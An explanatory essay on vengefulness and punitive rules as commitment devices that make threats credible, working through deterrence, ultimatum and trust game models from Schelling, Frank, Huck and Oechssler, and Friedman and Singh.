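# Vengeful and punitive dispositions as a way to make threats credible

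## Why a threat may need a real wish to carry it out

Someone with a vengeful disposition wants, as an end in itself, to harm those who have wronged him, and will do so even if it leaves him worse off. Economists and strategy scholars have been interested in this disposition since the 1950s because it can make threats believable. A person who cares only about his own gains often has no reason to retaliate once the harm has happened, and his opponents can work this out. A desire for revenge would give him a reason. Theorists of bargaining and nuclear deterrence first made this argument. Others later used it in evolutionary accounts of anger and other emotions, and more recently in work on computer programs and AI agents that can read one another's instructions.

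A threat is credible when the other side believes that the threatener will carry it out if its condition is met. Credibility is a problem when the threatener would have no incentive to do so. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a driver who threatens to ram any car that will not yield, although he would have no incentive to do it before the event or after. A firm that threatens to cut its price if a competitor does avoids this problem if it is only telling the competitor what would then be in its own interest.

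### The deterrence game

Suppose a challenger can seize a prize worth 4 from a defender. If it does, the defender can give way or retaliate, and retaliation hurts them both.

| What happens | Challenger gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger leaves the prize alone | 0 | 4 |
| Challenger seizes, defender gives way | 4 | 0 |
| Challenger seizes, defender retaliates | −2 | −3 |

The defender may announce that it will retaliate if the challenger seizes the prize. Game theorists work out whether the challenger should believe this by starting from the last decision and working back, a method called backward induction. At the last decision, the prize is already gone. The defender gets 0 if it gives way and −3 if it retaliates, so a defender that cares only about its own payoff gives way. The challenger foresees this and seizes the prize, because it gets 4 by seizing and 0 by holding back.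 The announcement doesn't change any of these payoffs, so it gives the challenger no reason to expect retaliation.

Another pair of plans is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its own plan alone. In this pair, the defender plans to retaliate and the challenger plans to stay away. The challenger would get −2 instead of 0 by seizing, and the defender already gets 4. But if the challenger did seize, the defender would give way rather than retaliate. Subgame perfection is a stricter standard that excludes such cases by requiring each player's plan to be the best one available from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. Only seizing followed by giving way meets that standard here.

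Suppose only the defender's wants change, so that it feels an inner reward, r, when it retaliates against a seizure. Retaliating is then worth r − 3 to it, while giving way is still worth 0, so it retaliates if r is above 3. A challenger that knows this expects −2 from seizing the prize and 0 from leaving it alone, so it leaves it alone. The defender keeps its 4 without having to retaliate, and so never receives r.

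The inner reward is not part of the defender's material payoff, which determines which types of agent spread. Acting on the taste for revenge lowers that payoff by 3, while having the taste, and having others know of it, raises it by 4. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment*, call this sort of behaviour "rationally irrational" because carrying out the act lowers the agent's fitness, but being committed to it beforehand raises it. They add that such commitment need not serve the common good. It does not in the deterrence game, where the two payoffs add up to 4 whether the challenger seizes the prize unopposed or stays at home. The taste for revenge only affects who gets the prize, and it creates the risk of a fight in which the payoffs add up to −5.

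### Binding oneself in advance

A taste for revenge is a commitment device, which is anything that makes an agent do something later that it would otherwise have no reason to do when the time came. Schelling based his account of such devices on the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, when he had read reviews of the founding book of game theory but not the book itself.

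His main example is the sale of a house. A buyer would pay up to $20,000, the seller knows this, and the buyer wants to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher achieves nothing. But suppose he makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and shows the seller the contract. Paying $19,000 would now cost him $24,000, more than the house is worth to him. His claim is now true, and the seller can take the offer or leave it. The bet works because it removes the buyer's option to pay more, and the seller can see that it does.

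Schelling noted a weakness in commitments made by contract. If a house buyer bets a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release him from the bet. A wish for revenge involves no third party whom an opponent could pay off. It can even defeat a contractual commitment, since Schelling grants that the buyer's scheme fails if the seller is angry enough to withhold the house out of spite.

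Schelling's essay mentions revenge only briefly. He suggests that a threatener might pretend to want revenge so much that it outweighs the damage to himself, but "this option is probably most readily available to the truly revengeful," because it is easier to convince people of something true than of something false. People without a real desire for revenge have to stake a reputation, sign a contract, or hand the decision to an agent who is paid for carrying out the threat and bears none of the harm.

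*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) brought to a wider public the idea that being less rational can help a person in a conflict. Schelling treats rationality as a set of separate capacities, including calculating correctly, receiving messages and controlling one's own actions, any of which can be a handicap. A person may therefore have good reason to want to be less than fully rational, or to give up control over his later actions so that his responses become automatic. Schelling mentions, secondhand, patients in mental hospitals who seem to cultivate a disregard for injury, which makes them hard to threaten and good at threatening others.

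### What the advantage depends on

In the deterrence game, the challenger stayed away because it knew what the defender wanted. Observability, meaning how accurately others can tell an agent's preferences before they act, was perfect. Suppose instead that the challenger cannot tell vengeful defenders from meek ones and can only estimate the probability p that it faces a vengeful one. Seizing then brings 4 if the defender is meek and −2 if it is vengeful, for an average of 4 − 6p. Staying away is better only if p is above 2/3.

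A challenger is deterred only if the chance of retaliation exceeds v/(v + h), where v is the value of the prize and h is the challenger's loss if the defender retaliates. With a prize worth 4 and a loss of 2, the chance must exceed two in three, which is a demanding condition. If the loss were 8, any chance above one in three would be enough. Below the threshold, a vengeful defender loses the prize like any other defender, then loses a further 3 by retaliating. Above it, defenders who would not retaliate are as well protected as vengeful ones, because challengers cannot tell them apart.

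The other condition is that challengers respond to threats. Schelling observed that a threat meant to deter cannot be too large, unless its size makes it hard to believe, because a threat that works is never carried out. This no longer holds when threats fail, and he noted that they often fail to control madmen and small children. A threat also cannot deter an opponent who has already committed himself to the act, and making one only guarantees the disaster. Two sane bargainers can reach this position by accident. In one of Schelling's cases, they negotiate by post, and each signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, so neither can back down. Two vengeful parties who disagree about what counts as a wrong could end up in much the same position.

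Suppose a share e of challengers cannot be deterred and go ahead even when they know that punishment will follow. A defender known to be vengeful keeps 4 against the others and loses 3 against these, so its average payoff is 4(1 − e) − 3e, or 4 − 7e. A defender known to be meek loses the prize to every challenger and gets 0. Being known as vengeful therefore gives the higher payoff as long as e is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent. With one undeterrable challenger in ten, the vengeful defender averages 3.3, but with eight in ten it averages −1.6 and would do better to be meek.

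The limit of 57 per cent depends heavily on how much the defender loses by retaliating. If that loss is 36 instead of 3, the taste for revenge stops benefiting the defender once one challenger in ten is undeterrable. The inner reward would also have to exceed 36 for the defender to retaliate at all. As retaliation becomes more harmful to the defender, the wish for it has to be stronger, and the defender can avenge fewer attacks before the taste does more harm than good.

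### Emotions as guarantors

Schelling wrote about tactics that people choose, which leaves open how people come to have a temper they didn't choose. In the 1980s two economists used evolution to explain this. Robert Frank's version starts from honesty. A blush gives away a lie, which is embarrassing at the time, but being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage in dealings that need trust. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) builds a model in which tastes are shaped by how well they solve problems of this kind, where people have to bind themselves to actions that will later look unattractive. These actions include keeping promises and carrying out threats when doing so is against their interests.

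Jack Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* was a working paper in 1984 and appeared in print in 1987. Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* followed in 1988. Reed and DeScioli, who test the theory in experiments, write in their 2017 review, *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, that Frank claimed natural selection shaped love, sympathy, jealousy and rage to work as commitment devices inside the person. On this theory, anger does for a threat what the bet did for the house buyer, as long as the anger shows. Reed and DeScioli report some evidence that an angry face makes demands more credible when they would otherwise look like bluffs.

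Threats and promises have different effects when people can choose whom they deal with. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that someone with money to entrust will look for a partner who feels bound to return a share, whereas someone making an offer would rather make it to a person who seldom refuses. People who readily refuse offers therefore get fewer partners. This doesn't harm the vengeful defender in the deterrence game, who benefits from being avoided, but in trade, being avoided could mean losing money.

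In *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, the anthropologist Daniel Fessler and the philosopher Katinka Quintelier object to Frank's use of the term "commitment device", which they reserve for actions someone takes to make a commitment binding. They argue that calling an emotion a device splits the person into a strategist and a creature of feeling whom the strategist exploits. This objection is largely about words, since the evolutionary story doesn't require a strategist inside the person. Their distinction between subjective and objective commitments matters more. A commitment is subjective if the person values the act for itself, and objective if he has changed the external consequences of backing out. A hypothetical bomber who longs for vengeance may still falter at the last moment, and is less reliable than one who has recorded a video announcing the attack and faces ostracism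 if he withdraws. They also hold that objective commitments are more reliable signals. If they are right, a desire for revenge doesn't depend on a third party who could be bribed, but it is harder for others to verify than a contract.

The strength of the taste also need not be fixed. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) model anger that depends on people's beliefs, and in their model stating a threat can itself create a credible commitment. They tested this in an experiment by letting one side send messages in some sessions but not others, and by asking participants what they expected. They report that the results support the model. In terms of the deterrence game, r may be higher after the defender has said what it will do.

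Hirshleifer (1993) pointed out in *The Affections and the Passions* that emotional people can survive competition with cool, self-interested players only if they end up with a higher material payoff, and that feeling better is not enough. Economists now check this condition with the indirect evolutionary approach. According to a survey by Alger and Weibull (2018), *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed the approach in 1992, and Güth and Hartmut Kliemt named it in 1998.

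Older evolutionary models programmed each individual to play a fixed strategy. In the indirect approach, individuals inherit preferences and do whatever best satisfies them given what the others do. The resulting material payoffs determine which preferences become more common. The usual test is to introduce a few mutants with a new preference into a population that lacks it and compare their payoffs with the residents'. In a population of meek defenders, a rare vengeful mutant whom everyone recognises gets 4 − 7e while the residents get 0, so its type spreads if e is low. If nobody can recognise the mutant, challengers go on assuming that defenders are meek. The mutant then loses the prize every time and a further 3, so a hidden taste for revenge cannot begin to spread this way.

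Alger and Weibull's survey treats two extremes, preferences that everyone knows and preferences that are wholly private. The case of the mimic, which looks vengeful but avoids the losses that come with taking revenge, lies between them. Akdeniz and van Veelen concede that mimics would have an advantage wherever signals are noisy, but set the problem aside because people do in fact behave as if committed, for example by taking revenge. That is a fair reason to think that the problem has a solution, but it does not show what the solution is.

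### Revenge, spite, rules and reputation

Several things other than a vengeful disposition can produce the same act of retaliation, and not all of them deter. Spite is an intrinsic motive, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want. Vengefulness is the form of spite that a wrong sets off. Hirshleifer calls standing goodwill or ill will towards particular people an affection, and a response to what someone has just done a passion. Vengefulness is a passion, while general spite is closer to standing ill will.

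Schelling noted that a threat of destruction may work only if it carries an implied promise not to destroy an opponent who complies. A generally spiteful defender, who would harm the challenger whatever it did, cannot make that promise. In the deterrence game, retaliation lowers the challenger's payoff from 4 to −2, a harm of 6. If the defender would inflict the same harm on a challenger that stayed away, the challenger would get −6 for staying away and −2 for seizing, so it would seize.

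A punitive rule is a fixed instruction to retaliate under stated conditions, and it needs no wish to do harm. Schelling's examples include a negotiator whose instructions nobody can change in time and a truck with a sign saying that the driver does not control the alarm. A defender known to be bound by such a rule keeps its payoff of 4, just as a vengeful defender does. If the rule is code that the challenger can read, the challenger can more easily know that the defender is bound. Outside the stated conditions, the rule does nothing, but an agent that wants revenge still has a reason to look for other ways to get it.

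Finally, a defender with no desire for revenge may punish for the sake of later gains. Schelling describes threateners who point out that carrying out one threat will make their next one more credible. Suppose the defender expects one more challenger, who would otherwise seize, and thinks that retaliating now will deter that challenger with probability q. Retaliating means giving up 3 now for an expected later gain of 4q, so a purely self-interested defender will do it if q is above 3/4. In an encounter that both sides know to be the last, there is no later gain, and such a defender gives way. If everyone also knows that the defender is purely self-interested, retaliating in the encounter before that cannot change what anyone expects in the last one, and by backward induction the defender gives way in every encounter. A vengeful defender retaliates in the last encounter as readily as in the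 first. Retaliation against a stranger whom one will never meet again, with nobody watching, is therefore much better evidence of a real wish for revenge than retaliation between neighbours.

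## Rejecting unfair offers in the ultimatum game

Much of the evidence on revenge between strangers comes from the ultimatum game. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published an experiment on it in 1982. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share; otherwise, neither gets anything.

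Suppose the sum is 10 and the proposer offers 2. A responder who refuses gives up 2 to deny the proposer 8. If the two will never meet again, refusing gains the responder nothing, so it is a small act of costly revenge. By backward induction, a responder who wants only money accepts anything above zero, and a proposer who knows this offers as little as possible.

Real players behave differently. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) cites figures that Harrison and McCabe compiled from three earlier studies, in which 43 per cent of proposers offered an equal split and responders rejected more than 52 per cent of offers below a quarter of the sum. The pattern also appears when players meet only once and anonymously, so the desire to build a tough reputation cannot fully explain it.

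Even a selfish proposer does better to share equally if enough responders will reject low offers at their own expense. If responders refuse an offer of 2 out of 10 about 52 per cent of the time, a proposer who makes it earns 3.84 on average, while one who offers half earns 5. Equal offers therefore need not come from generosity, but responders' willingness to lose money still needs explaining.

### When proposers can see who would refuse

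Güth and Yaari's 1992 paper studied a simple game between two players who know each other's preferences. Alger and Weibull report that a taste for reciprocating, which includes answering a bad turn with a bad turn, was evolutionarily stable in that game, meaning that once everyone has it, a few mutants without it earn less than the rest.

The same reasoning applies to the ultimatum game. A proposer who can recognise a vengeful responder offers 5, because the responder would reject an offer of 2 and leave him with nothing. He offers only 2 to an ordinary responder, who will accept it. The vengeful responder therefore earns 3 more than the ordinary one and never has to refuse an offer. This advantage doesn't depend on the size of the population or on players meeting more than once.

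Perfect visibility, however, would predict offers well above the usual equal split. Akdeniz and van Veelen analyse a version in which proposers can see the smallest offer that each responder will accept. Selection favours proposers who meet high demands, because those who refuse get nothing. As proposers become more accommodating, responders who demand more do better, so demands keep rising. Responders would end up with nearly everything, which is as far from an equal split as the selfish prediction is.

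Huck and Oechssler object to the assumption that proposers can recognize vengeful responders, because ordinary responders have a reason to mimic them. They therefore ask whether a taste for punishing unfair offers could spread if proposers could not tell the two types apart at all.

### Revenge in small groups

In the model, the proposer can offer only an equal split or a fixed low amount. Some responders want only money. Others, the vengeful type, also get an inner reward from refusing a low offer, and this reward is larger than the low offer but smaller than an equal share. If the sum is 10 and the low offer is 2, vengeful responders refuse 2 and accept 5. The two types differ only as responders. As proposers, both try to earn as much as they can, so the vengeful are not especially fair to others.

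Everyone plays everyone else twice, once in each role. Proposers know how many people in the population are vengeful but not which ones, and each chooses a single offer for all his encounters before play begins. Responders see the offer and don't need to know anything about the proposer. After each round, the type with the higher average material payoff becomes more common.

In this model, vengeful responders get no better offers than anyone else and lose money each time they refuse. But selection depends on relative payoff, so it can still favor refusal when the responder loses less than the other group members do on average. Refusing an 8–2 split costs the responder 2 and the proposer 8, so the average payoff of the other n − 1 members falls by 8/(n − 1). This is more than 2 only if n is below 5.

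That illustration uses a single refusal. The condition in the paper is N < 2/ε, where N is the population size and ε is the low offer when the sum to be divided is 2, so the low offer must be a smaller fraction of the sum than 1/N. An offer of 2 out of 10 corresponds to an ε of 0.4, which gives the same limit of 5.

A group of four illustrates the whole process. The table gives each member's total earnings from six games, three as proposer and three as responder. In each game the players divide a sum of 10, and a low offer is 2.

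| Vengeful members | Who makes low offers | An ordinary member earns | A vengeful member earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone | 30 | – |
| 1 | Everyone | 22 | 24 |
| 2 | Only the vengeful | 24 | 26 |
| 3 | Nobody | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | Nobody | – | 30 |

A lone vengeful member deters nobody from making low offers. These offers are still profitable because most people accept them, and he refuses all three that he receives. He earns 6 less than he would in a group of ordinary people, but each of the others earns 8 less, so he ends up with more than they do.

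Deterrence begins when two members are vengeful. An ordinary proposer then faces two people who would refuse a low offer and one who would accept it, so he offers half. A vengeful proposer faces one vengeful person and two ordinary ones, since he doesn't play against himself, and still earns slightly more from low offers. Once three members are vengeful, nobody makes low offers and everyone earns 30 again. The remaining ordinary member is as well protected as the others, so selection no longer favours either type.

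The taste for revenge therefore spreads at first because it harms competitors, and only later because it makes a threat credible. In a group of six, a lone vengeful member would earn 40 and the others 42, so his type would die out. If three of the six were vengeful from the start, everyone would offer half and vengeful members would be at no disadvantage. In groups above the size limit, the outcome depends on how many members are vengeful at the start.

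Huck and Oechssler then divide a larger population into groups, each of which splits when it reaches a maximum size. People occasionally change type or group at random, and payoffs are compared across the whole population. If the maximum size is below 2/ε, almost all offers are equal splits in the long run, regardless of the starting point or the size of the total population. If the maximum is larger, some groups may share equally while in others everyone makes and accepts low offers.

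The proof relies on the fact that one vengeful mutant can be enough to turn a selfish group into a fair one, while turning a fair group back takes at least two mutations. When mutations are very rare, the population therefore spends nearly all its time in the fair state, though it could take very long to get there. The lone vengeful member in the table earns 24 while the rest of his group earns 22, but he also competes with people in groups without a vengeful member, who earn 30.

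The result also depends on proposers who think ahead. When Huck and Oechssler give each player a fixed strategy instead of preferences, low offers prevail. In a population where everyone offers half and refuses anything less, people who would accept any offer lose nothing, so their numbers can drift upwards. Eventually there are enough of them for low offers to earn more than fair ones. Returning to fair offers then takes two mutations, one to produce a player who refuses low offers and another to produce a proposer who offers half. The second mutation is unnecessary if proposers know the make-up of their group and respond to it. Huck and Oechssler admit that assuming they know this is demanding.

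Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that the small-group case is the relevant one if people evolved to live in small groups. This is hard to accept as a full explanation of the experiments, because in a group of 30 the low offer would have to be less than a thirtieth of the sum, or about 3 per cent, and people regularly refuse much more than that. People in small communities also do not seem especially quick to refuse. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite research by Henrich and colleagues in which participants from rich Western countries had higher average thresholds for accepting an offer than people in almost any of 15 small-scale societies. This is weak evidence against the model, though, since even a small village has many more than five people.

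### Commitment and its rivals

Akdeniz and van Veelen think that a benefit from commitment explains refusals better than the usual theories of cooperation do. Those theories mostly concern the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can give something up to provide the other with a larger benefit, so they explain why people would make sacrifices for others. A refusal in the ultimatum game leaves both players worse off, and being known as someone who refuses only secures a larger share of a fixed sum. Refusing is therefore much closer to the deterrence game than to helping someone.

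Akdeniz and van Veelen also consider repeated play as an alternative explanation for these rejections. If people evolved among neighbours they met repeatedly, they might treat a stranger in a laboratory the same way. Against this, Akdeniz and van Veelen cite experiments by Dal Bó and Fréchette in which participants adjusted their behaviour quite accurately to the chance of another round. They add that players gain little from repetition in the ultimatum game, because two people who take turns as proposer do almost as well if each keeps the whole sum on his own turn as they do if they always share it.

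A responder who will meet the same proposer again can profit from refusing a low offer, even if the total stays the same, because refusing may win a larger share later. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) found that responders demanded more when later proposers could see their past answers, as one would expect if they were building a reputation. But responders also refused some offers when later proposers could not see their answers. Repetition can explain those refusals only if responders were following a habit formed in repeated dealings elsewhere.

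Population structure, meaning that people interact mostly with relatives or members of their own group, fails for another reason. Models of it usually give people a fixed concern for another person's payoff, positive towards relatives and perhaps negative towards people less closely related to them than usual. A fixed negative concern could explain refusals. If a responder counts each unit that the proposer receives as a loss of s, an 8–2 split is worth 2 − 8s to him. He refuses it if s is above 1/4, and still accepts an equal split if s is below 1. Huck and Oechssler's small-group effect works like such a concern, with s equal to 1/(n − 1).

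Akdeniz and van Veelen reply that people who were spiteful towards everyone would not return money entrusted to them or give it to strangers, and many people do both. Economists often turn instead to inequity aversion, a dislike of having either less or more than someone else. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder who loses a units of utility for each unit the proposer is ahead values the 8–2 split at 2 − 6a, and rejects it if a is above 1/3. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that kin selection does not make people feel goodwill towards someone when they are ahead and spite towards the same person when they are behind.

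The experiments they cite are also hard to reconcile with any fixed concern about payoffs. Blount (1995) found that responders refused less often when a computer had generated the offer. Falk and colleagues found that responders were more tolerant of an unequal split when the proposer's only alternative was even more unequal. In each comparison, the offered payoffs were the same, but the proposer's responsibility for them differed. Commitment explains this well, since a threat can only influence someone who has a choice.

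One result that Akdeniz and van Veelen use against inequity aversion is also hard to explain by revenge. Yamagishi and colleagues ran a version of the game in which refusing cost the responder her share but left the proposer's untouched. Some responders still refused, which increased the inequality and did the proposer no harm. Anger or pride may make people refuse even when refusing achieves nothing, in which case not every refusal in the ordinary game is an attempt to take revenge.

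Partner choice is the easiest rival explanation to dismiss, because it favours people who seldom refuse offers. A norm that benefits the whole group is more plausible, because a fixed sum may do more good when shared equally. Kagel and colleagues tested something close to this with chips that were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. An efficient norm would give more chips to the player who valued them more, but the other player got more. Akdeniz and van Veelen also mention mafia bosses who punish anyone whose envelope is too light. Refusing light envelopes moves money from poor to rich and destroys some of it, but it makes others pay.

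Refusals might also be mistakes. Refusing a tiny offer loses the responder little, so selection or learning would remove the habit only slowly, and proposers would have to allow for it. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, tested several models built on this idea. In one of them, by Rand and colleagues, each mutant drew its smallest acceptable offer at random from the whole range, so mutation pulled the average towards half. When Akdeniz and van Veelen limited mutations to small steps, selection had to be much weaker to produce the averages seen in experiments. All the models of this type also predicted that the smallest acceptable offer would most often be close to zero and that higher demands would be steadily rarer, which does not match the distribution in laboratory data.

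This is good evidence that a disposition to refuse unfair offers brings some benefit, but that benefit may not be commitment. Huck and Oechssler's vengeful responders also gain from refusing, through their standing in a small group. Comparison with other species doesn't settle which explanation is right. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that chimpanzees also live in groups and meet repeatedly, yet lack the human preference for refusing unfair offers. They suggest that commitment works only on proposers who can put themselves in the responder's place. But Huck and Oechssler's model also needs proposers who think ahead.

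Commitment explains which offers people refuse better than repeated play, population structure or partner choice do. It explains less well how refusers benefit, because proposers must be able to detect the commitment. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that detection need not be reliable, as long as being committed sometimes brings a better offer. They cite evidence that people can identify refusers from photographs slightly better than chance.

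Suppose proposers dividing a sum of 10 offer 5 to anyone they take to be vengeful and 2 to everyone else. A vengeful responder whom they recognise with probability q earns 5q on average, since he refuses the low offers. An ordinary responder whom they mistake for a vengeful one with probability m earns 2 + 3m. If proposers make that mistake 30 per cent of the time, they must recognise vengeful responders at least 58 per cent of the time for those responders to earn as much as ordinary ones. With a low offer of 1, the figure falls to 44 per cent. A slight ability to judge who is vengeful could therefore sustain the refusal of very small offers, but proposers would need to judge much better to sustain the refusal of a fifth of the sum.

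## Revenge in a trust game where temperament is only partly visible

People can probably recognise a very vengeful person more easily than a mildly vengeful one. Friedman and Singh (2009), in *Equilibrium vengeance*, build this into a model of people who meet at random in a large population, and ask whether a taste for revenge can survive there and how strong it will become. An avenger in a large population cannot gain by lowering his competitors' average payoff, as he could in Huck and Oechssler's small groups, so for the taste to survive, his gains from deterrence must make up for what he loses by taking revenge.

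### From a temper to a threat

One player, the truster, can opt out, which leaves both players with 0, or trust his partner. The partner can then cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or betray him, which gives the partner 2 and the truster −1. A partner who cares only about his own payoff betrays. The truster foresees this and opts out, so both get 0 instead of 1. A credible threat can therefore leave both players better off here, whereas in the deterrence game it only affected who got the prize.

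Friedman and Singh then let a betrayed truster take revenge. He can lower his partner's payoff by any amount h, at a cost to himself of c per unit of harm. Betrayal also makes him angry, and he gets an inner reward of v ln h from the harm he does. Here v measures the strength of his temper, and someone with v = 0 has no wish for revenge. The reward is not part of his material payoff. After a betrayal he chooses h to make the following as large as possible:

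−1 − ch + v ln h

One more unit of harm costs him c and gives him satisfaction of about v/h, which falls as the harm h grows. He stops where v/h equals c, so he inflicts a harm of v/c at a total cost of v. This reduces the partner's payoff from betrayal to 2 − v/c. If v is greater than c, that is less than the 1 the partner would get by cooperating.

Suppose c is 0.5 and v is 0.6. The avenger inflicts a harm of 1.2, so betrayal leaves the partner with 0.8. A partner who knows this cooperates, so the avenger can safely trust him. If the partner betrays anyway, the avenger ends up with −1.6, while an unvengeful truster would have had −1.

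### Accidents and misjudged tempers

Friedman and Singh add two kinds of noise to this game. The first is a tremble, which happens at rate e and makes a player do the opposite of what he intended. A truster who meant to opt out may twist an ankle and have to depend on his partner, and a partner who meant to cooperate may oversleep and fail to do so. Avengers punish accidental betrayals too, which lowers their own payoffs.

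The second kind of noise is misperception. With probability a, the partner mistakes a vengeful truster for an unvengeful one, or the reverse. Friedman and Singh simplify the range of tempers to two levels, and they argue that selection would push people towards these levels anyway. A share x of trusters have temper v, which is above c, and the rest have none.

The partner doesn't know the truster's real temper, so he estimates the average v of trusters who look like this one and have also chosen to trust. He betrays if the estimate is below c and cooperates if it is above. With two types, he cooperates if the chance of facing an avenger is greater than c/v. If c is 0.5 and v is 2, revenge lowers the partner's payoff by 4, and a chance above one in four is enough to deter him.

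Friedman and Singh work through an example with these values, a tremble rate of 5 per cent and a misperception rate of 10 per cent. They first look for short-run equilibria, in which the mix of types is fixed and everyone does the best he can given what he knows. There are seven families of these, and the table shows the three in which each type follows a single plan.

| Share of trusters who are vengeful | Who tries to trust | Whom partners try to cooperate with | An unvengeful truster earns | A vengeful truster earns |
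|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.6% | Nobody | Nobody | −0.045 | −0.140 |
| 0.2% to 13.6% | Only the vengeful | Those who look vengeful | −0.036 | 0.418 |
| 75% or more | Everyone | Everyone | 0.855 | 0.760 |

When avengers are very rare, someone who looks vengeful is probably an unvengeful person whom the partner has misjudged, so his looks don't protect him. When at least 75 per cent of trusters are vengeful, partners cooperate even with someone who looks meek, because he is likely enough to be vengeful. When avengers make up between 0.2 and 3.6 per cent, the outcome depends on what people expect. If partners believe that only the vengeful choose to trust, trusting is evidence of vengefulness, and looking vengeful works as a deterrent. The other four families are mixtures of these plans, and one of them covers the range from 13.6 to 75 per cent.

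Most of these equilibria would not last. Where only the vengeful trust, they earn more than the unvengeful, so their share grows until it passes 13.6 per cent and the equilibrium disappears. Where everyone trusts, the unvengeful are as well protected as the vengeful and lose nothing by avenging accidents, so they earn 0.095 more. The share of the vengeful then falls below 75 per cent, and that equilibrium disappears too.

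### Two outcomes that last

Friedman and Singh also require that in a long-run equilibrium, all surviving types earn the same material payoff and no other type could earn more. They compare this to a competitive industry, where firms enter and leave until all kinds of firms are equally profitable. With this requirement added, only two equilibria remain.

In one of them, every truster is unvengeful and tries to opt out, and partners betray anyone who trusts them. Nobody gains anything except by accident. A vengeful newcomer is too rare to change what partners expect, and taking revenge leaves him worse off whenever he trusts someone by accident.

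In the other, both types survive and both try to trust. Most partners cooperate with everyone, but a few betray trusters who look meek. These betrayals keep the two types doing equally well, because the unvengeful are betrayed more often while the vengeful lose more each time. The share of vengeful players settles at the level where just enough meek-looking trusters are vengeful that a partner gains nothing on average by betraying them.

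The strength of the avengers' temper is also a result of the model. Friedman and Singh assume that partners misjudge a temper of strength v with probability

a = ½ exp(−kv²)

where k is the precision with which people read tempers. If v is close to zero, the partner can only guess, and if v is very large, he is almost never wrong. A stronger temper therefore prevents more betrayals but makes each remaining one more expensive to avenge. In equilibrium, these effects balance at the margin.

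If k and c are both 0.5 and trembles happen 5 per cent of the time, the formulas give a v of about 1.4. Partners misjudge about 19 per cent of trusters, 71 per cent of trusters are vengeful, and about 8 per cent of partners act on how trusters look. Both types of truster earn about 0.75, compared with −0.045 in the equilibrium without avengers. Partners earn about 0.90 instead of 0.10.

Tempers are more violent where they are harder to read. If k is only 0.1, v rises to about 4.5. Trusters then earn about 0.58 and partners about 0.72, both less than when tempers are easier to read. Partners misjudge only about 7 per cent of trusters, because even poor judges can usually recognise such violent tempers. Friedman and Singh prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. As people get better at reading tempers, equilibrium tempers become so much milder that mistakes become more common.

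### When the mixed outcome exists

The central result of the paper, its Proposition 2, gives three conditions under which there is exactly one equilibrium with mutual gains:

- c is between 0 and 1;
- k is between 0 and 0.6;
- e is above 0 but below a limit that rises with k, from about 0.13 when k is 0.1 to about 0.23 when k is 0.5.

The only other equilibrium has no avengers, and it exists for any positive k and c and any tremble rate below one half.

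The condition on c means that the avenger must lose less from revenge than his target does. Friedman and Singh note that a higher c can still work, but may require a lower limit on k.

The condition on e limits how common accidental betrayals can be. The more often they happen, the more a vengeful temper lowers its owner's payoff, and the more partners must single out people who look meek for the two types to do equally well. Beyond the limit, partners would betray unvengeful people so often that the unvengeful would do better to opt out.

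The condition on k means that people must be able to read tempers, but not too well. If k is close to zero, only an extremely violent temper stands out, and if nobody's v can exceed 10, k has to be above about 0.028. If k is above about 0.61, avengers would earn more with a temper slightly stronger or weaker than the one at which the two types earn the same. This upper limit comes from this model's mixture of types and its formula for perception, so it doesn't show that a clearer view of tempers would always eliminate revenge.

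Friedman and Singh find similar results with other payoffs and several other formulas for perception. But the formula they try in which misjudgments fall only in proportion to 1/v produces no equilibrium with gains. They tentatively suggest that a stronger temper then does too little to help others perceive it accurately. They also conjecture that a noisy ultimatum game would have two outcomes similar to the trust game's, one with greedy offers and no avengers, and one with more generous offers and a mixture of types.

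The mixed equilibrium is less secure than the proposition suggests. The proof shows that tempers slightly stronger or weaker than the equilibrium one earn less, but a much milder temper can earn more. In the example with k at 0.5, the perception formula implies that a truster with a v just above 0.5 would pass for fully vengeful about 56 per cent of the time. When he trusted someone, he would be betrayed about 8.1 per cent of the time, compared with 6.3 per cent for an established avenger, but he would give up only 0.5 each time he took revenge, instead of 1.4. He would earn about 0.76, slightly more than the 0.75 that both established types earn.

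This may be an artefact of the formula, since an entirely unvengeful truster passes for vengeful only 19 per cent of the time in the same population. But it means that the equilibrium survives only if mild-tempered people cannot pass so easily for violent-tempered ones. Friedman and Singh leave open whether a population would return to the equilibrium after a disturbance, although in their simulations a population that starts nearby seems to return to it, on average over time.

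### How a temper could get started

Because the equilibrium without avengers always exists, a population also needs some way to leave it. Friedman and Singh (2004), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, call this the threshold problem. If c is 0.5, a truster with a v of 0.3 inflicts a harm of 0.6 on anyone who betrays him. Betrayal still yields 1.4, so he deters nobody and loses 0.3 every time he takes revenge. Selection that works through small changes would therefore push mild tempers back towards zero, even though a temper above 0.5 would be advantageous.

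In the working paper *Equilibrium Vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2002) draw a truster's material payoff as a curve that slopes gently down as vengefulness (v) rises, jumps up where v equals c, and then slopes down again. If partners saw tempers perfectly, the best temper would be just above c. Misperception smooths out the jump, because partners mistake some people just above c for meek, so the best temper is somewhat stronger. They therefore say that a moderate amount of misperception can help to stabilise a high level of vengefulness. People at the bottom of the curve still lose by becoming slightly more vengeful.

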